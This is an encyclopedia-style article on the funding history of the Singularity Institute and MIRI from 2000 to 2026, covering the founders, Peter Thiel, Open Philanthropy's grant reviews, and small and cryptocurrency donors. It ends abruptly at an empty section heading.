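# Who funded the Singularity Institute and MIRI, 2000 to 2026

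## Who have the main donors been, and who paid in the early years?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit organisation in Berkeley, California, concerned with artificial intelligence that would surpass people in general ability. Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI). They used "singularity" to mean the creation of a smarter-than-human mind through technology. They intended to build such a mind themselves, but within a few years they had put its safety first. The institute then devoted much of its effort to conferences and other outreach. It took its present name in January 2013 as it turned to full-time research, and it now campaigns against building superintelligence.

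Gifts have paid for most of the institute's work, and the early ones were much smaller than the later ones. The Atkinses supported Yudkowsky until late 2002. A few individuals funded the institute until 2005, and from 2006 PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel led a group of larger donors. MIRI received $61.6 million in contributions from 2010 to 2024, about nine tenths of it in 2016 or later, according to figures from its yearly public tax return (Form 990) collected in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*.

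MIRI keeps a public ranking of its supporters, MIRI's *Top Contributors*, which it last updated on 30 April 2026. Two of the largest donors are missing from it. One is an anonymous investor in the cryptocurrency Ethereum, whose 2021 gift appears, from MIRI's own announcement, in Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a wiki page that Issa Rice began. The other is Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder, who gave $10 million early in 2026. With those two added, the funders of $500,000 or more whose sums are public are these:

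| Funder | Amount | Who they are, or what the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous Ethereum investor | at least $15,592,829 | The 2021 gift alone; the same donor also gave in 2018 |
| Open Philanthropy | $15,925,143 | Grantmaker that spends mainly Moskovitz's and Cari Tuna's money; now Coefficient Giving |
| Dustin Moskovitz | $10,000,000 | Gift of early 2026 |
| Vitalik Buterin | $5,411,216 | Co-founder of Ethereum |
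| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $3,372,000 | Grant process that divides mainly Jaan Tallinn's money |
| Jaan Tallinn | $1,631,447 | Developer of Skype and Kazaa |
| Thiel Foundation | $1,627,000 | Peter Thiel's private foundation |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | $1,101,000 | Includes grants of $600,000 in 2019 and $300,000 in 2020 |
| EA Funds Long-Term Future Fund | $788,994 | Grantmaking fund |
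| Jed McCaleb | $773,137 | Developer of the Ripple and Stellar currency systems |
| Loren Merritt | $750,000 | Developer of the x264 video software |
| Edwin Evans | $639,196 | Donor since at least 2004, later chair of MIRI's board |
| Richard Schwall | $573,730 | Founder of Saving Humanity from Homo Sapiens |
| Blake Borgeson | $510,492 | Member of MIRI's board |

The anonymous investor is first in the table because MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* puts that donor first, above Open Philanthropy, in a separate list of everyone who has given at least $500,000. The list doesn't give amounts, but if it is ordered by size, the investor's 2018 gift must have added at least $332,000 to the 2021 gift. The list also includes two other anonymous Ethereum investors, one who gave in 2017 and one who gave in 2026. The table's top two rows together equal about half of all the contributions MIRI reported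 for 2010 to 2024.

MIRI's ranking includes "matching funds leveraged" in the total for anyone who has given in the past five years. A matching grant is a pledge to add a set sum for each dollar that others give, up to a cap. Someone who gave $5,000 and drew another $5,000 from a matcher may therefore be listed at $10,000. The matcher's row may well include the second $5,000 too, in which case adding up the rows would count it twice. The separate rows for Tallinn and SFF are largely one man's money, and together they come to about $5 million.

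MIRI counts 4,872 contributors over its whole history, but its *Top Contributors* page names fewer than 200 of them, those who gave $5,000 or more and wished to be recognised. The page does not list Robert F. Zahra Jr., who gave $123,000 in 2007, or Brian and Sabine Atkins, whose gifts must have passed $5,000 within months. Its totals also change over time, so a figure from the page means little without its date. An earlier version listed Open Philanthropy at $14,758,050 and Tallinn at $1,085,447.

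### Brian and Sabine Atkins, 2000 to 2002

Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur, met Yudkowsky on the Extropy chat list, where both had been active for several years, according to *Yudkowsky* (2005), a weak source because it is a blog's copy of the Wikipedia article of that time. The two incorporated the institute in Georgia on 27 July 2000 with Sabine Atkins, then Sabine Stoeckel. On its tax return they gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". "Friendly" was Yudkowsky's term for an AI with benevolent goals.

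Yudkowsky put it more bluntly that September, in a message that Atkins quoted in a reply: "We're here to build the superintelligence." Atkins shared the ambition. In an October 2000 post, *Re: JOIN THE EXI! FUND THE REVOLUTION!*, Atkins (2000) explained that by the singularity Yudkowsky meant a friendly one. He thought that without discussions like those on the list, AI researchers would go off "doing clueless stuff" with a much higher chance of ending badly, and added that they were doing so anyway. The institute's first funder therefore had safety in mind from the start, at least as a reason why the right people should build superintelligence first.

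The institute made no public appeal for donations in its first eight months. It obtained tax-exempt status in April 2001, and Yudkowsky (2001) announced in *SingInst receives tax-exempt status!* that it was now accepting donations. Before then, its money presumably came from the founders, in practice the Atkinses.

The best evidence for what the couple paid is a thread from 7 November 2002, in which Brian Atkins told supporters that he and Sabine could no longer support the institute materially. He wrote that the reason was solely financial and that they still thought SIAI well worth helping. Both stayed on the board. The institute's main fund and plans would continue as before, and only Yudkowsky's research fellowship would lose its funding. Yudkowsky (2002) gave the fellowship's terms in the same thread, *Finding new support for SIAI Research Fellowship*. He received $24,000 a year and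 lived rent-free on property the Atkinses owned. He guessed that $32,000 a year would keep him at the same standard, which puts the housing and other help at about $8,000.

No total for the couple's gifts appears in any of these records. If the fellowship ran at the same rate from incorporation to the end of October 2002, a stretch of 27 months, the cash would come to about $54,000, or $72,000 at Yudkowsky's figure for parity. But that is arithmetic on two assumptions, and it leaves out whatever else the couple paid for. The tax returns do not fill the gap. Brandon Reinhart (2011), in *SIAI—An Examination*, went through the institute's returns as an outsider deciding whether to donate, and had no data for 2000 or 2001. ProPublica lists a return for 2001 but extracts figures only from 2010 onwards. (Reinhart did decide to donate. MIRI now lists him at $50,050.)

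The fellowship paid for Yudkowsky's time. In those years he wrote *Creating Friendly AI*, a book-length work of June 2001 on the design of benevolent goal systems, and a draft of *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, the institute's most detailed account of how a mind might work. In July 2001 SIAI also launched Flare, a programming language intended for seed AI, but dropped it by 2003. The 2005 encyclopedia article attributed the failure to SIAI's ignorance of the theory it would need. Yudkowsky also mentioned, in a notice that became Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, that SIAI was starting to promote Friendly AI to other AI projects.

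### Small gifts and a change of plan, 2003 to 2005

When the Atkinses withdrew, an earlier major donor, whom Yudkowsky did not name, gave enough for four more months. After that, Yudkowsky planned to live on savings. If no new support came, he would look for a job that left him some energy for the work, which he said he would count as failure. He did not expect large foundations to help. He thought most had interests too narrow for a project like his, had funding cycles that were too slow, and were "run by committees whose members are afraid of looking foolish to each other". He thought individuals were the most likely source of money, followed by small foundations whose one or two founders could decide quickly. Donors of these two kinds largely funded the institute for the next decade.

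Because Yudkowsky was also a director, SIAI had a rule, not required by law, that it could pay him only from gifts that donors had released for the fellowship. Reinhart found the same practice in the returns for 2002 to 2005, which list Yudkowsky's pay as research grants and note that no public funds went into them. Yudkowsky drew a salary from 2006.

The sums were very small. *The SIAI Voice by the Singularity Institute* (Emerson 2004), a bulletin by the institute's new executive director, Tyler Emerson, lists the donors for March and April 2004. Edwin Evans gave $7,000, more than three quarters of the money. Mikko Rauhala gave $1,200, two others gave $200 each, and five people had standing monthly gifts of $10 to $150. Emerson was looking for larger donors to match up to $10,000, all of it for what he called a "subsistence salary" for Yudkowsky. The drive that followed, from July to October,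 raised $35,000. According to Reinhart, SIAI ended the year with $32,450.

SIAI's plan changed in these lean years. In the bulletin, Emerson still gave the aim as building the world's first artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine with broad, human-like competence, and reported that SIAI had begun to recruit programmers. But SIAI had also adopted a policy that it would not begin a project capable of destroying humanity until someone had proved that the result would be good for everyone. The theory of Friendliness therefore had to come first, and much of it was missing. A group that takes such a rule seriously has to do safety research until it has the proof. By 2005 SIAI's public work also looked like that of a safety research group. Yudkowsky was writing chapters for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, and SIAI gave talks on AI and existential risk at Stanford and elsewhere.

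SIAI was slower to change its formal wording. It kept the original purpose on its tax returns through 2006, then changed it for 2007 to developing "safe, stable and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence" and fostering a research community. Whichever date one uses, SIAI adopted the rule about proof before Thiel gave money, when it had no wealthy donor whose wishes could have prompted the rule.

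In February 2005 the institute moved from Atlanta to Silicon Valley, where dozens of its donors and supporters lived. Thiel made his first gift within the year.

### Peter Thiel, 2006 to 2015

Thiel had made tens of millions of dollars from the sale of PayPal to eBay in 2002 and ran a hedge fund. Between 20 December 2005 and 19 February 2006, he matched other people's gifts to SIAI up to $100,000, and donors gave enough to reach that limit. He joined the institute's board of advisors a few days before the drive ended. Including his match, the drive raised nearly six times as much as the 2004 drive.

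A larger challenge, for $400,000, followed in 2007. Fight Aging!'s *A Little Friendly Cooperative Competition* (2007) credits it to Thiel and reproduces the pledge, which offered $200,000 in matching funds and $50,000 more if donors matched half of the challenge within 45 days. The stated reason was that the ideas of a singularity and of Friendly AI were "relevant now" and that SIAI was making "unique contributions to these critical areas of knowledge". Reinhart found $125,000 from Thiel in the accounts for 2007, well short of the pledge, so either other donors took up only part of the match or some of the money came in another year. Zahra gave $123,000 and Brian Cartmell $75,000, bringing the large gifts of 2007 to $323,000. Thiel gave a little under two fifths of that total.

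Thiel also worked with SIAI and the inventor Ray Kurzweil to start the Singularity Summit, a conference first held at Stanford in May 2006 and then every year until 2012. It is unclear how much of his money went into it. Admission was free until 2008, so the early Summits needed subsidy, and the 2007 Summit cost $101,577. Fees and sponsors later covered the costs, and the Summit made a surplus in 2010. The 2011 meeting in New York drew more than 900 people, and Thiel was among the speakers, as SIAI reported in *Singularity Institute $100,000 end-of-year fundraiser only 20% filled so far* (2011). Programme income, which came entirely from the Summit in 2010, made up 17% of the institute's revenue that year and 30% in 2011.

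SIAI's outreach also grew beyond the Summit. In 2009 Yudkowsky started LessWrong, a website on human rationality that also helped with recruiting, and SIAI began to bring in visiting fellows. When the charity evaluator GiveWell interviewed SIAI in February 2011, SIAI described part of its work as evangelism, which would lay the groundwork for a team to build Friendly AI later. According to the interview notes (GiveWell, 2011), the fellows programme cost about $15,000 a month and Yudkowsky's salary was about $80,000 a year, more than three times the fellowship that the Atkinses had paid.

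In 2009 SIAI lost $118,803 to theft, nearly as much as Thiel had given two years before, and Reinhart judged its assets too small to cover a year's spending. He also found "a heavy reliance on major donor support", where he had expected a broad base of small donors. Thiel was the largest donor.

In December 2010 Thiel invited other rich people to San Francisco to hear presentations from eight organisations, including SIAI and groups working on ocean cities and the reversal of ageing. He offered to match what each guest gave until New Year's Day, up to $1,000 per organisation. Wade Roush put the attendance at about 200 in his Xconomy article *Peter Thiel Challenges Silicon Valley's Wealthy to Back "Breakthrough" Philanthropic Causes*. Thiel could therefore have owed SIAI at most about $200,000, and only if every guest had given it the full $1,000. He made a single argument for all eight organisations,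 and none of it was specific to the dangers of AI. He separated technologies that copy what already works from those that make the best things in the world "qualitatively and dramatically better", and said that attempts at the second kind will always look weird because nobody has done them before.

Later that month Tallinn and Evans ran their own match, covering up to $125,000 in donations to SIAI, so by then Thiel was no longer the only donor who could back a fundraising drive.

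### The turn to research, and Thiel's last large match

On 6 December 2012 Singularity University, a separate organisation, announced that it had acquired the institute's conference, the Summit. The same day, in MIRI's *2012 Winter Matching Challenge* (2012), the institute told donors that a much larger share of their money would go to research in 2013. It had just held a week-long workshop on an open problem in Friendly AI, and it held five more the following year. In April 2013 its executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, confirmed that it would do less public outreach and concentrate on the mathematics of Friendly AI.

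According to its accounts, MIRI's spending fell from $1,314,099 in 2012 to $702,093 in 2013, and its programme income fell from $295,086 to $1,203. MIRI had given up a source of earned income for work that only donors would fund, and contributions rose by about a third that year, to $1,329,419.

Thiel was one of the main donors. For the winter of 2013 he offered to match every gift dollar for dollar until 15 January 2014, and to give three dollars for each dollar from "new large donors". *MIRI's Winter 2013 Matching Challenge* (2013) defined these as people who had given less than $5,000 in total and now gave or pledged at least $5,000. A $5,000 gift from someone who had previously given $1,000 would therefore draw $15,000 from Thiel, while the same gift from a donor already past the threshold would draw $5,000. One LessWrong reader commented on the announcement that he had given $5,000 on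 these terms and was saying so publicly to encourage others.

The triple rate was meant to draw in new donors. In a comment on GiveWell's blog that December, Carl Shulman wrote that a funder with this aim should not spend the match on people already committed, and he cited Thiel's triple rate as a direct way to pay for newcomers. The rate also used up the match faster. MIRI capped Thiel's contribution at $250,000, which would match $250,000 in ordinary gifts but only about $83,000 in new large ones. MIRI did not expect to reach the cap without substantial use of the triple rate. Donors reached it three weeks early, and MIRI (2013) named Patrick LaVictoire, later one of its researchers, as the donor who finished the drive.

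The 2006 and 2013 matches and the 2007 gift total $475,000, less than a third of the $1,627,000 that MIRI credits to the Thiel Foundation. MIRI's list does not break down the rest. According to Timelines, Thiel stopped funding MIRI in 2015.

Thiel has since distanced himself from MIRI and criticised it in public. One possible explanation is that he backed people who wanted to build AI and who later turned against the technology. SIAI's own statements partly support this. When he made his first gift, SIAI's declared purpose was still to create a self-improving AI. Boing Boing's *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* (2007) relayed an announcement that the 2007 challenge would fund a long-term programme "to develop safe, stable self-improving systems". In 2008 SIAI made a grant that helped to found OpenCog, an open-source project to write a general AI, under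 the institute's director of research, Ben Goertzel. The institute played the project down after Emerson left in 2009, and Goertzel stepped down the next year.

The other part of the account is wrong. A year and a half before Thiel first matched donations, SIAI had published its rule against building AI before proving it safe, and its 2007 appeal mentioned both "the opportunity and the risk". By the winter of 2013, MIRI was no longer involved in the Summit or OpenCog and was raising money for mathematical research on safety. Thiel matched donations for that research three to one.

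## Why did Open Philanthropy fund research it doubted?

Thiel stopped funding MIRI in 2015, and Open Philanthropy made its first grant to MIRI the next year. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, had once advised donors against MIRI while he was co-executive director of GiveWell. Staff from GiveWell and from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, later ran Open Philanthropy together. Karnofsky's doubts went back at least to June 2010, when he wrote on the GiveWell blog that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" but that he did not see the institute as a strong opportunity for a donor.

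### The 2012 critique

People had repeatedly asked GiveWell to evaluate SIAI, and in May 2012 Karnofsky explained on LessWrong why it would not recommend the institute. His main objections were to SIAI's plan. He put the chance of catastrophe above 90% if SIAI switched on a superintelligent machine it had built, even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked its argument that the machine's goals were Friendly. The argument might contain a mistake, its definition of safety might be wrong, or the machine might have a false picture of the world. Nobody could test for these errors beforehand, because the first experiment would be switching on the machine itself.

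He also thought that SIAI had ignored a safer kind of AI, which he called a "tool". Google Maps is a tool because it scores possible routes and shows the best one to a driver, who decides whether to take it. An "agent" would choose the best action and carry it out itself. Karnofsky thought that a very intelligent tool could help people solve the problem of Friendliness, and he had found almost nothing from SIAI on why advanced AI would have to be an agent. He concluded that SIAI's theory would most likely have no effect on the risk of extinction, and that any effect it did have would be to raise the risk. Finally, he objected that SIAI's scenario depended on a sudden jump to general AI, and that theory written beforehand would be useless if specialised tools changed the world first. He thought there was a more than 90% chance that SIAI's distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would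 turn out to be meaningless or unimportant.

Karnofsky's complaints about the organisation were just as serious. SIAI published little, and its core staff seemed to spend more time on LessWrong posts and rationality training than on theory. The 2009 theft had cost it more than a fifth of that year's budget. It also lacked impressive endorsements. Karnofsky did not count Thiel's support as one, because he had seen no public statement by Thiel agreeing with SIAI's specific views. He thought Thiel might be giving to support the Summit, or to increase interest in ambitious technology.

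Karnofsky rejected the argument that SIAI's goal was important enough to justify a gift even if the chance of success was tiny. He also didn't think donors should support a group merely because nobody else worked on its cause. He wrote that withholding money from SIAI would probably serve its mission better than donating, although he thought it should have some funding. He considered reducing extinction risks a promising cause and suggested that donors set money aside for it.

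Luke Muehlhauser, who read a draft, replied that each complaint was either correct or one SIAI had not answered clearly in writing. The institute switched to full-time research in 2013, which dealt with one complaint and gave Karnofsky's colleagues something more definite to judge.

### The 2016 review

They judged Agent Foundations, MIRI's mathematical programme on how an ideal reasoning agent would work and could be made reliable. MIRI called much of this work "highly reliable agent design". *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) calls it "one of the most controversial and ambitious approaches" to AI safety. The research fell between academic fields, so few people were clearly qualified to assess it.

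Open Philanthropy therefore set up an unusually long review. MIRI first sent it five papers or results from the previous 18 months that MIRI considered noteworthy. Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI to favour work by newer staff, partly to show what another hire might contribute. Four of the five were about logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too much computing to check. The fifth was about how a computer system can reason reliably about programs like itself.

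Open Philanthropy had four technical advisers: Paul Christiano of UC Berkeley, Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford, Christopher Olah of Google Brain and Dario Amodei of OpenAI. Two of them reviewed each of the four written papers. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews of these papers from seven computer science professors and one graduate student. MIRI had asked Open Philanthropy to keep the fifth result confidential, so no outsider reviewed it. Christiano and Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk, heard it in person and wrote their own reviews. Dewey separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda and whether it would make AI safer. Finally, Dewey, Karnofsky, the advisers and Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, met for a day to compare impressions.

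Reviewers found MIRI's work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", except for the paper on self-reasoning by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, whose outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written it. Open Philanthropy judged that all the reviewed work together was about what one would expect from "an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student" in one to three years. The advisers thought a supervised student would have produced substantially more. This compared poorly with MIRI's spending, which was $1.65 million in 2015 alone, but the judgement covered only five of MIRI's results, weighted towards the work of new staff.

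Open Philanthropy also doubted that success would matter much. Its advisers generally did not think solving MIRI's research problems was crucial to reducing the risk from AI. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy was less sure of this judgement than of the one about progress, because some advisers thought a version of MIRI's approach could be valuable if someone pursued it well.

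MIRI had expected bad reviews. It told Beckstead beforehand that it saw only an 8% chance that outside reviewers would think one of the logical uncertainty papers was good on its own, and a 20% chance for another. It also warned that reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without much more discussion, whether or not MIRI had made real progress. If that is right, the bad reviews are weak evidence against the work, but donors also have few outside ways to judge it. Open Philanthropy saw no compelling alternative to the reviews.

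In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Nate Soares (2016), by then MIRI's executive director, called the reviews "a very valuable record" of how experts responded to the papers. In its announcement of the grant, MIRI (2016) described most of the criticisms as reasonable but disagreed about two papers on logical uncertainty that reviewers had thought unimportant. These papers had led directly to the confidential fifth result, "logical induction", and MIRI took this as a sign that they had been steps in the right direction.

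### Why $500,000

Open Philanthropy thought a case could be made for any grant from $0 to $1.5 million a year. With $1.5 million a year for two years, MIRI could have hired four to six more full-time researchers and largely stopped worrying about fundraising. Open Philanthropy ruled this out because of its doubts about Agent Foundations.

Open Philanthropy funded MIRI mostly for reasons other than its papers. It admitted that it might be wrong about the research. Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these problems longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI. Other funders were unlikely to step in if the work turned out to be valuable. MIRI would also add to the small number of people working on AI safety. It was unusually pessimistic about standard methods, and Open Philanthropy thought it useful for someone in the field to concentrate on how those methods could fail.

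Part of the grant was a reward for past work. Open Philanthropy's staff and advisers broadly agreed that MIRI deserved some money for having written at length, as early as 2001, about how to give an AI the right goals, when few others did. MIRI had also given substantial early support to two groups that Open Philanthropy by then funded, the Center for Applied Rationality and SPARC. Open Philanthropy also thought it fair to pay something for the considerable time MIRI's senior staff had spent on the review.

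MIRI's plans had also changed. In May 2016 it announced an additional research agenda, on the safety of AI systems developed from the machine learning methods of the time. Open Philanthropy hoped it might rate this work more highly than MIRI's earlier research, but did not review it because MIRI had hardly begun. Open Philanthropy was not confident that MIRI would do the work well. Only one MIRI researcher, the recently hired Jessica Taylor, had much practical experience of machine learning. Open Philanthropy also worried that MIRI's undiplomatic manner had discouraged mainstream AI researchers from taking an interest in AI safety.

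Open Philanthropy chose to give $500,000 for one year, about a quarter of MIRI's budget, because it thought that amount would "most accurately signal our attitude". This was close to what it expected to offer good academic researchers in the field. It saw a strong chance of renewing the grant after a year, but planned a deeper reassessment after two, when it would want a stronger case for Agent Foundations, impressive results from the machine learning agenda, or some other new benefit.

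### Dewey's 10% and the 2017 renewal

Dewey gave his own view of highly reliable agent design in a 2017 essay, before the renewal. If the work reached maturity and little other safety research took place, he thought it had about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build safe AI. He knew of no one who had used a complete mathematical description of this kind to fix or design a working AI system, and the work had won few strong advocates among AI researchers.

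He then halved the figure to 10%, because he saw a more promising approach in training systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. That would leave less for MIRI's theory to contribute. He still wanted the theory funded, since few others would fund it, but he thought MIRI was already about the right size for this work, and he was ambivalent about paying for it to grow.

Soares answered that some mistakes look small early in a design but become very hard to undo. He compared them to a decision in the early 1970s about how the C programming language marks the end of a piece of text, which still causes security flaws. He did not expect an AI to need a proof of safety before anyone could run it, and he thought a seriously flawed design would most likely fail to work. But he expected a good theory of reasoning to help with many kinds of failure at once, as probability theory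 already helps in machine learning.

Dewey and Soares disagreed largely about timing, and their exchange did not settle the question. Dewey expected that if AI developers lacked some basic understanding, failures in earlier, weaker systems would probably reveal the gap while there was still time to fill it. Soares thought developers would find it very hard to work out the missing theory late in a project.

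In October 2017 Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years. This was more than the $3 million it had decided against giving in 2016, although the yearly rate of $1.25 million was a little lower. Open Philanthropy gave its reasons in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*.

Open Philanthropy's main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher, whom it did not name. MIRI describes logical induction as a way of assigning reasonable probabilities to conjectures in mathematics and computer science. It can reach good estimates before anyone has proved them, as a mathematician may become confident of a pattern from many examples.

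The reviewer was interested in AI safety and had an outstanding reputation in machine learning, and Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody comparable who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. So the result that contributed most to the renewal was the one that no outsider had reviewed in 2016. The review gave some support to MIRI's defence of the papers that led up to that result. But it was one person's opinion, and Open Philanthropy wrote that it would not generally make such a large grant on that basis alone. On balance, its advisers' views and arguments still left it sceptical, and it had become more confident only in the weaker claim that MIRI's research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable".

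Dewey's estimate was a 10% chance of a real contribution to safe AI, which is larger than the tiny chances in the argument Karnofsky had rejected in 2012. A funder that accepts that most of its grants will fail can reasonably fund work with a 10% chance of success.

Open Philanthropy had also become less worried about what a large grant would signal. In 2016 it had made few grants in AI safety, so a large one to MIRI could have looked like an endorsement of MIRI's approach over others. By late 2017 it had made several more grants in the field, and it aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget.

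### A committee sets the sum

A grant of $150,000 followed in June 2018. According to Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — AI Safety Retraining Program*, it was for stipends that would let programmers and other technical people leave their jobs for three to six months to move into AI safety.

From 2019, Open Philanthropy used a small committee of its own staff and outside advisers to set the size of its general support for its larger grantees in effective altruism. It had found it hard to judge how much these organisations should receive, and harder still to oversee them properly. Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* describes the procedure. Members read material from the organisations, met to discuss it, and each proposed how to divide a fixed budget among the grantees, with the option of saving some of the money. Open Philanthropy averaged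 the proposals, so one sceptical member could reduce a grant but not block it. If three members had voted to give MIRI $0, $2 million and $4 million, it would have received $2 million.

Based on the committee's votes, Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI a two-year grant of $2,112,500 in February 2019. This added to the 2017 grant, which still had a year's payment left. MIRI (2019) calculated that its support from Open Philanthropy would rise from $1.4 million in 2018 to about $2.31 million in 2019. That November, Open Philanthropy added $540,000 to the new grant, bringing it to $2,652,500.

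The largest grant, made in February 2020, was $7,703,750 over two years. MIRI was also due about $1.06 million in 2020, the second half of the 2019 grant as the committee first set it. The two sums total $8.76 million, or $4.38 million a year, which MIRI (2020) put at roughly 60% of its predicted budgets for 2020 and 2021.

That was three and a half times the yearly rate of the 2017 grant, yet Open Philanthropy wrote that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before. Most of the increase came from MIRI's growth. If $1.25 million was about half of MIRI's budget in 2017, the 2020 figures imply that the budget nearly tripled, from about $2.5 million to about $7.3 million. Open Philanthropy's share of it rose somewhat. Open Philanthropy did not publish a new assessment of the research with the grant.

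### Ben Delo's share

MIRI told its supporters in 2020 that $1.46 million of the new grant came from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. Delo had agreed to provide funds, at first about $5 million a year, for Open Philanthropy to spend on causes that affect the long-term future.

On 1 October 2020 the CFTC (2020), the US regulator of derivatives markets, announced a civil case against BitMEX's owners, including Delo. Federal prosecutors also charged him with violating the Bank Secrecy Act (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Founders And Executives Of Off-Shore Cryptocurrency Derivatives Exchange Charged*). Open Philanthropy then dropped the partnership and corrected its earlier announcement to say that it had never received any money from Delo, and that Moskovitz and Tuna had paid in full for the grants it had expected him to share.

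MIRI received the full sum either way. But Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* still reflects the original split. It lists $6,243,750, which excludes Delo's expected part, so adding up the Good Ventures entries gives a total that is $1.46 million too low.

### After 2020

The published grants are these:

| Awarded | Amount | Purpose and term |
|---|---|---|
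| 2016 | $500,000 | General support, one year |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | General support, three years |
| June 2018 | $150,000 | Retraining stipends |
| February 2019 | $2,652,500 | General support, two years, with the November addition |
| February 2020 | $7,703,750 | General support, two years |
| Total | $14,756,250 | |

In November 2021 MIRI credited Open Philanthropy with only $1,800 more than this total. By April 2026 MIRI's list showed $15,925,143, so MIRI had added about $1.17 million to its figure since November 2021. No known grant page accounts for the increase. MIRI's totals can include matching funds, but the $1,800 difference in 2021 leaves room for almost none in Open Philanthropy's total up to then. A later payment that Open Philanthropy did not announce separately seems more likely.

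Neither organisation appears to have publicly explained why the large grants stopped. The 2020 grant covered two years. As that period ended in February 2022, Open Philanthropy closed the committee that had set the grant's size and passed the work to two of its teams. MIRI needed a renewal less by then, because it had received large cryptocurrency gifts in 2021 and had given up its main research push. These circumstances could explain why the grants stopped even if Open Philanthropy had made no new judgement against MIRI, though it had never withdrawn its earlier one. Moskovitz gave again in early 2026, this time under his own name, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026).

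## How much came from small donors, and how much from cryptocurrency?

Open Philanthropy never meant to pay for all of MIRI's work, and individuals supplied most of the rest. Hundreds of people gave each year, but a few gave most of the money, and several of the largest gifts were in cryptocurrency. The cryptocurrency gifts that MIRI reported for 2013, 2017, 2018 and 2021 total about $24 million, roughly two fifths of all the contributions it received from 2010 to 2024.

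### The yearly fundraisers

In 2014 MIRI's supporters turned out in unusual numbers for a giving campaign called SVGives. Its main fundraisers over the next five years brought in these sums:

| Fundraiser | Raised | Donors | Average | Against MIRI's targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2015 | $631,957 | 263 | $2,403 | Passed the second of five, $500,000 |
| Autumn 2016 | $589,248 | 251 | $2,348 | Missed the lowest, $750,000 |
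| December 2017 | $2,504,625 | 358 | $6,996 | Doubled the highest, $1.25 million |
| Winter 2018 | $951,817 | 348 | $2,735 | Passed $500,000, missed $1.2 million |
| December 2019 | $601,120 | at least 259 | about $2,300 | Missed $1 million |

For the 2015 drive, Soares (2015) told donors what MIRI would do at each level of funding. With $250,000 it would hire one to three more researchers, and with $6 million it would start a second research team with a different approach. MIRI offered no matching funds that summer, because the large donors who usually provided them gave directly. The drive was still its largest to date. In 2016, MIRI warned that a few regular donors were giving less than usual, and it ended that year's drive about $160,000 short. Other donors made up the difference before Christmas.

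Small donors gave little of the money in MIRI's 2017 drive. According to MIRI, the five largest named gifts came to nearly $1.6 million, or 64% of the total. Another 42 donors gave between $5,000 and $50,000 each, adding $631,595, and 75 gave between $500 and $5,000, adding $113,556. The remaining donors, about 235 people or two thirds of the total, presumably gave less than $500 each. Even if each had given $500, they would have supplied less than 5% of the money.

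The fundraisers also became a smaller part of MIRI's income. Its two fundraisers in 2015 brought in $960,000, or 60% of its $1.6 million in revenue. In 2018 the fundraiser brought in 19% of the $5.1 million that MIRI raised, according to MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019).

### Donors from effective altruism

MIRI wrote many of its appeals for people in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to try to find where giving does the most good. Some of its supporters were "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary.

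These donors argued about MIRI in public. When MIRI posted its 2016 appeal on the movement's forum, one commenter wrote that its assurances did not easily justify an organisation that spent $2 million a year, given how poorly Open Philanthropy had rated its papers. The commenter bet Carl Shulman $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review would be no more favourable, and lost.

Raising for Effective Giving, a charity that raises money from professional poker players, brought MIRI several large matching gifts. In December 2017 the players Dan Smith, Tom Crowley and Martin Crowley matched donations to MIRI and nine other organisations. MIRI's donors reached the $300,000 cap on its match within two weeks. MIRI's *Our 2018 Fundraiser Review* (2019) reports that a similar drive a year later matched $229,000, with Aaron Merchak and Martin Crowley paying MIRI's share of the match. The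 online poker site PokerStars gave $115,000 through the same charity in 2018.

Smaller donors worked hard to find matching funds. On Giving Tuesday in 2018, Facebook and PayPal offered $7 million to match donations on Facebook, and donors to all charities used it up within 16 seconds. Before the money ran out, 11 MIRI supporters, including Richard Schwall, one of MIRI's largest individual donors, made 20 gifts totaling $40,072. MIRI also won 91% of a small matching pool in Ethereum, which was divided by a formula that heavily weighted the number of donors. MIRI had 64 qualifying donations, and the runner-up had 22. The whole campaign brought MIRI only about $31,000. Matching money of all kinds made up about 37% of the 2018 fundraiser.

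The Long-Term Future Fund, which pools donations and lets its managers choose the recipients, gave MIRI $529,000 in 2018. Nearly all of this was one grant of $488,994, which EA Meta Fund's *July 2018* (2018) lists among Nick Beckstead's recommendations. MIRI (2018) told supporters that the grant was mainly for organisational improvements. Beckstead, who was then leaving his post at the fund, had also led Open Philanthropy's 2016 investigation of MIRI, so the grant was not an independent judgement by a second funder.

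### Cryptocurrency, 2013 to 2018

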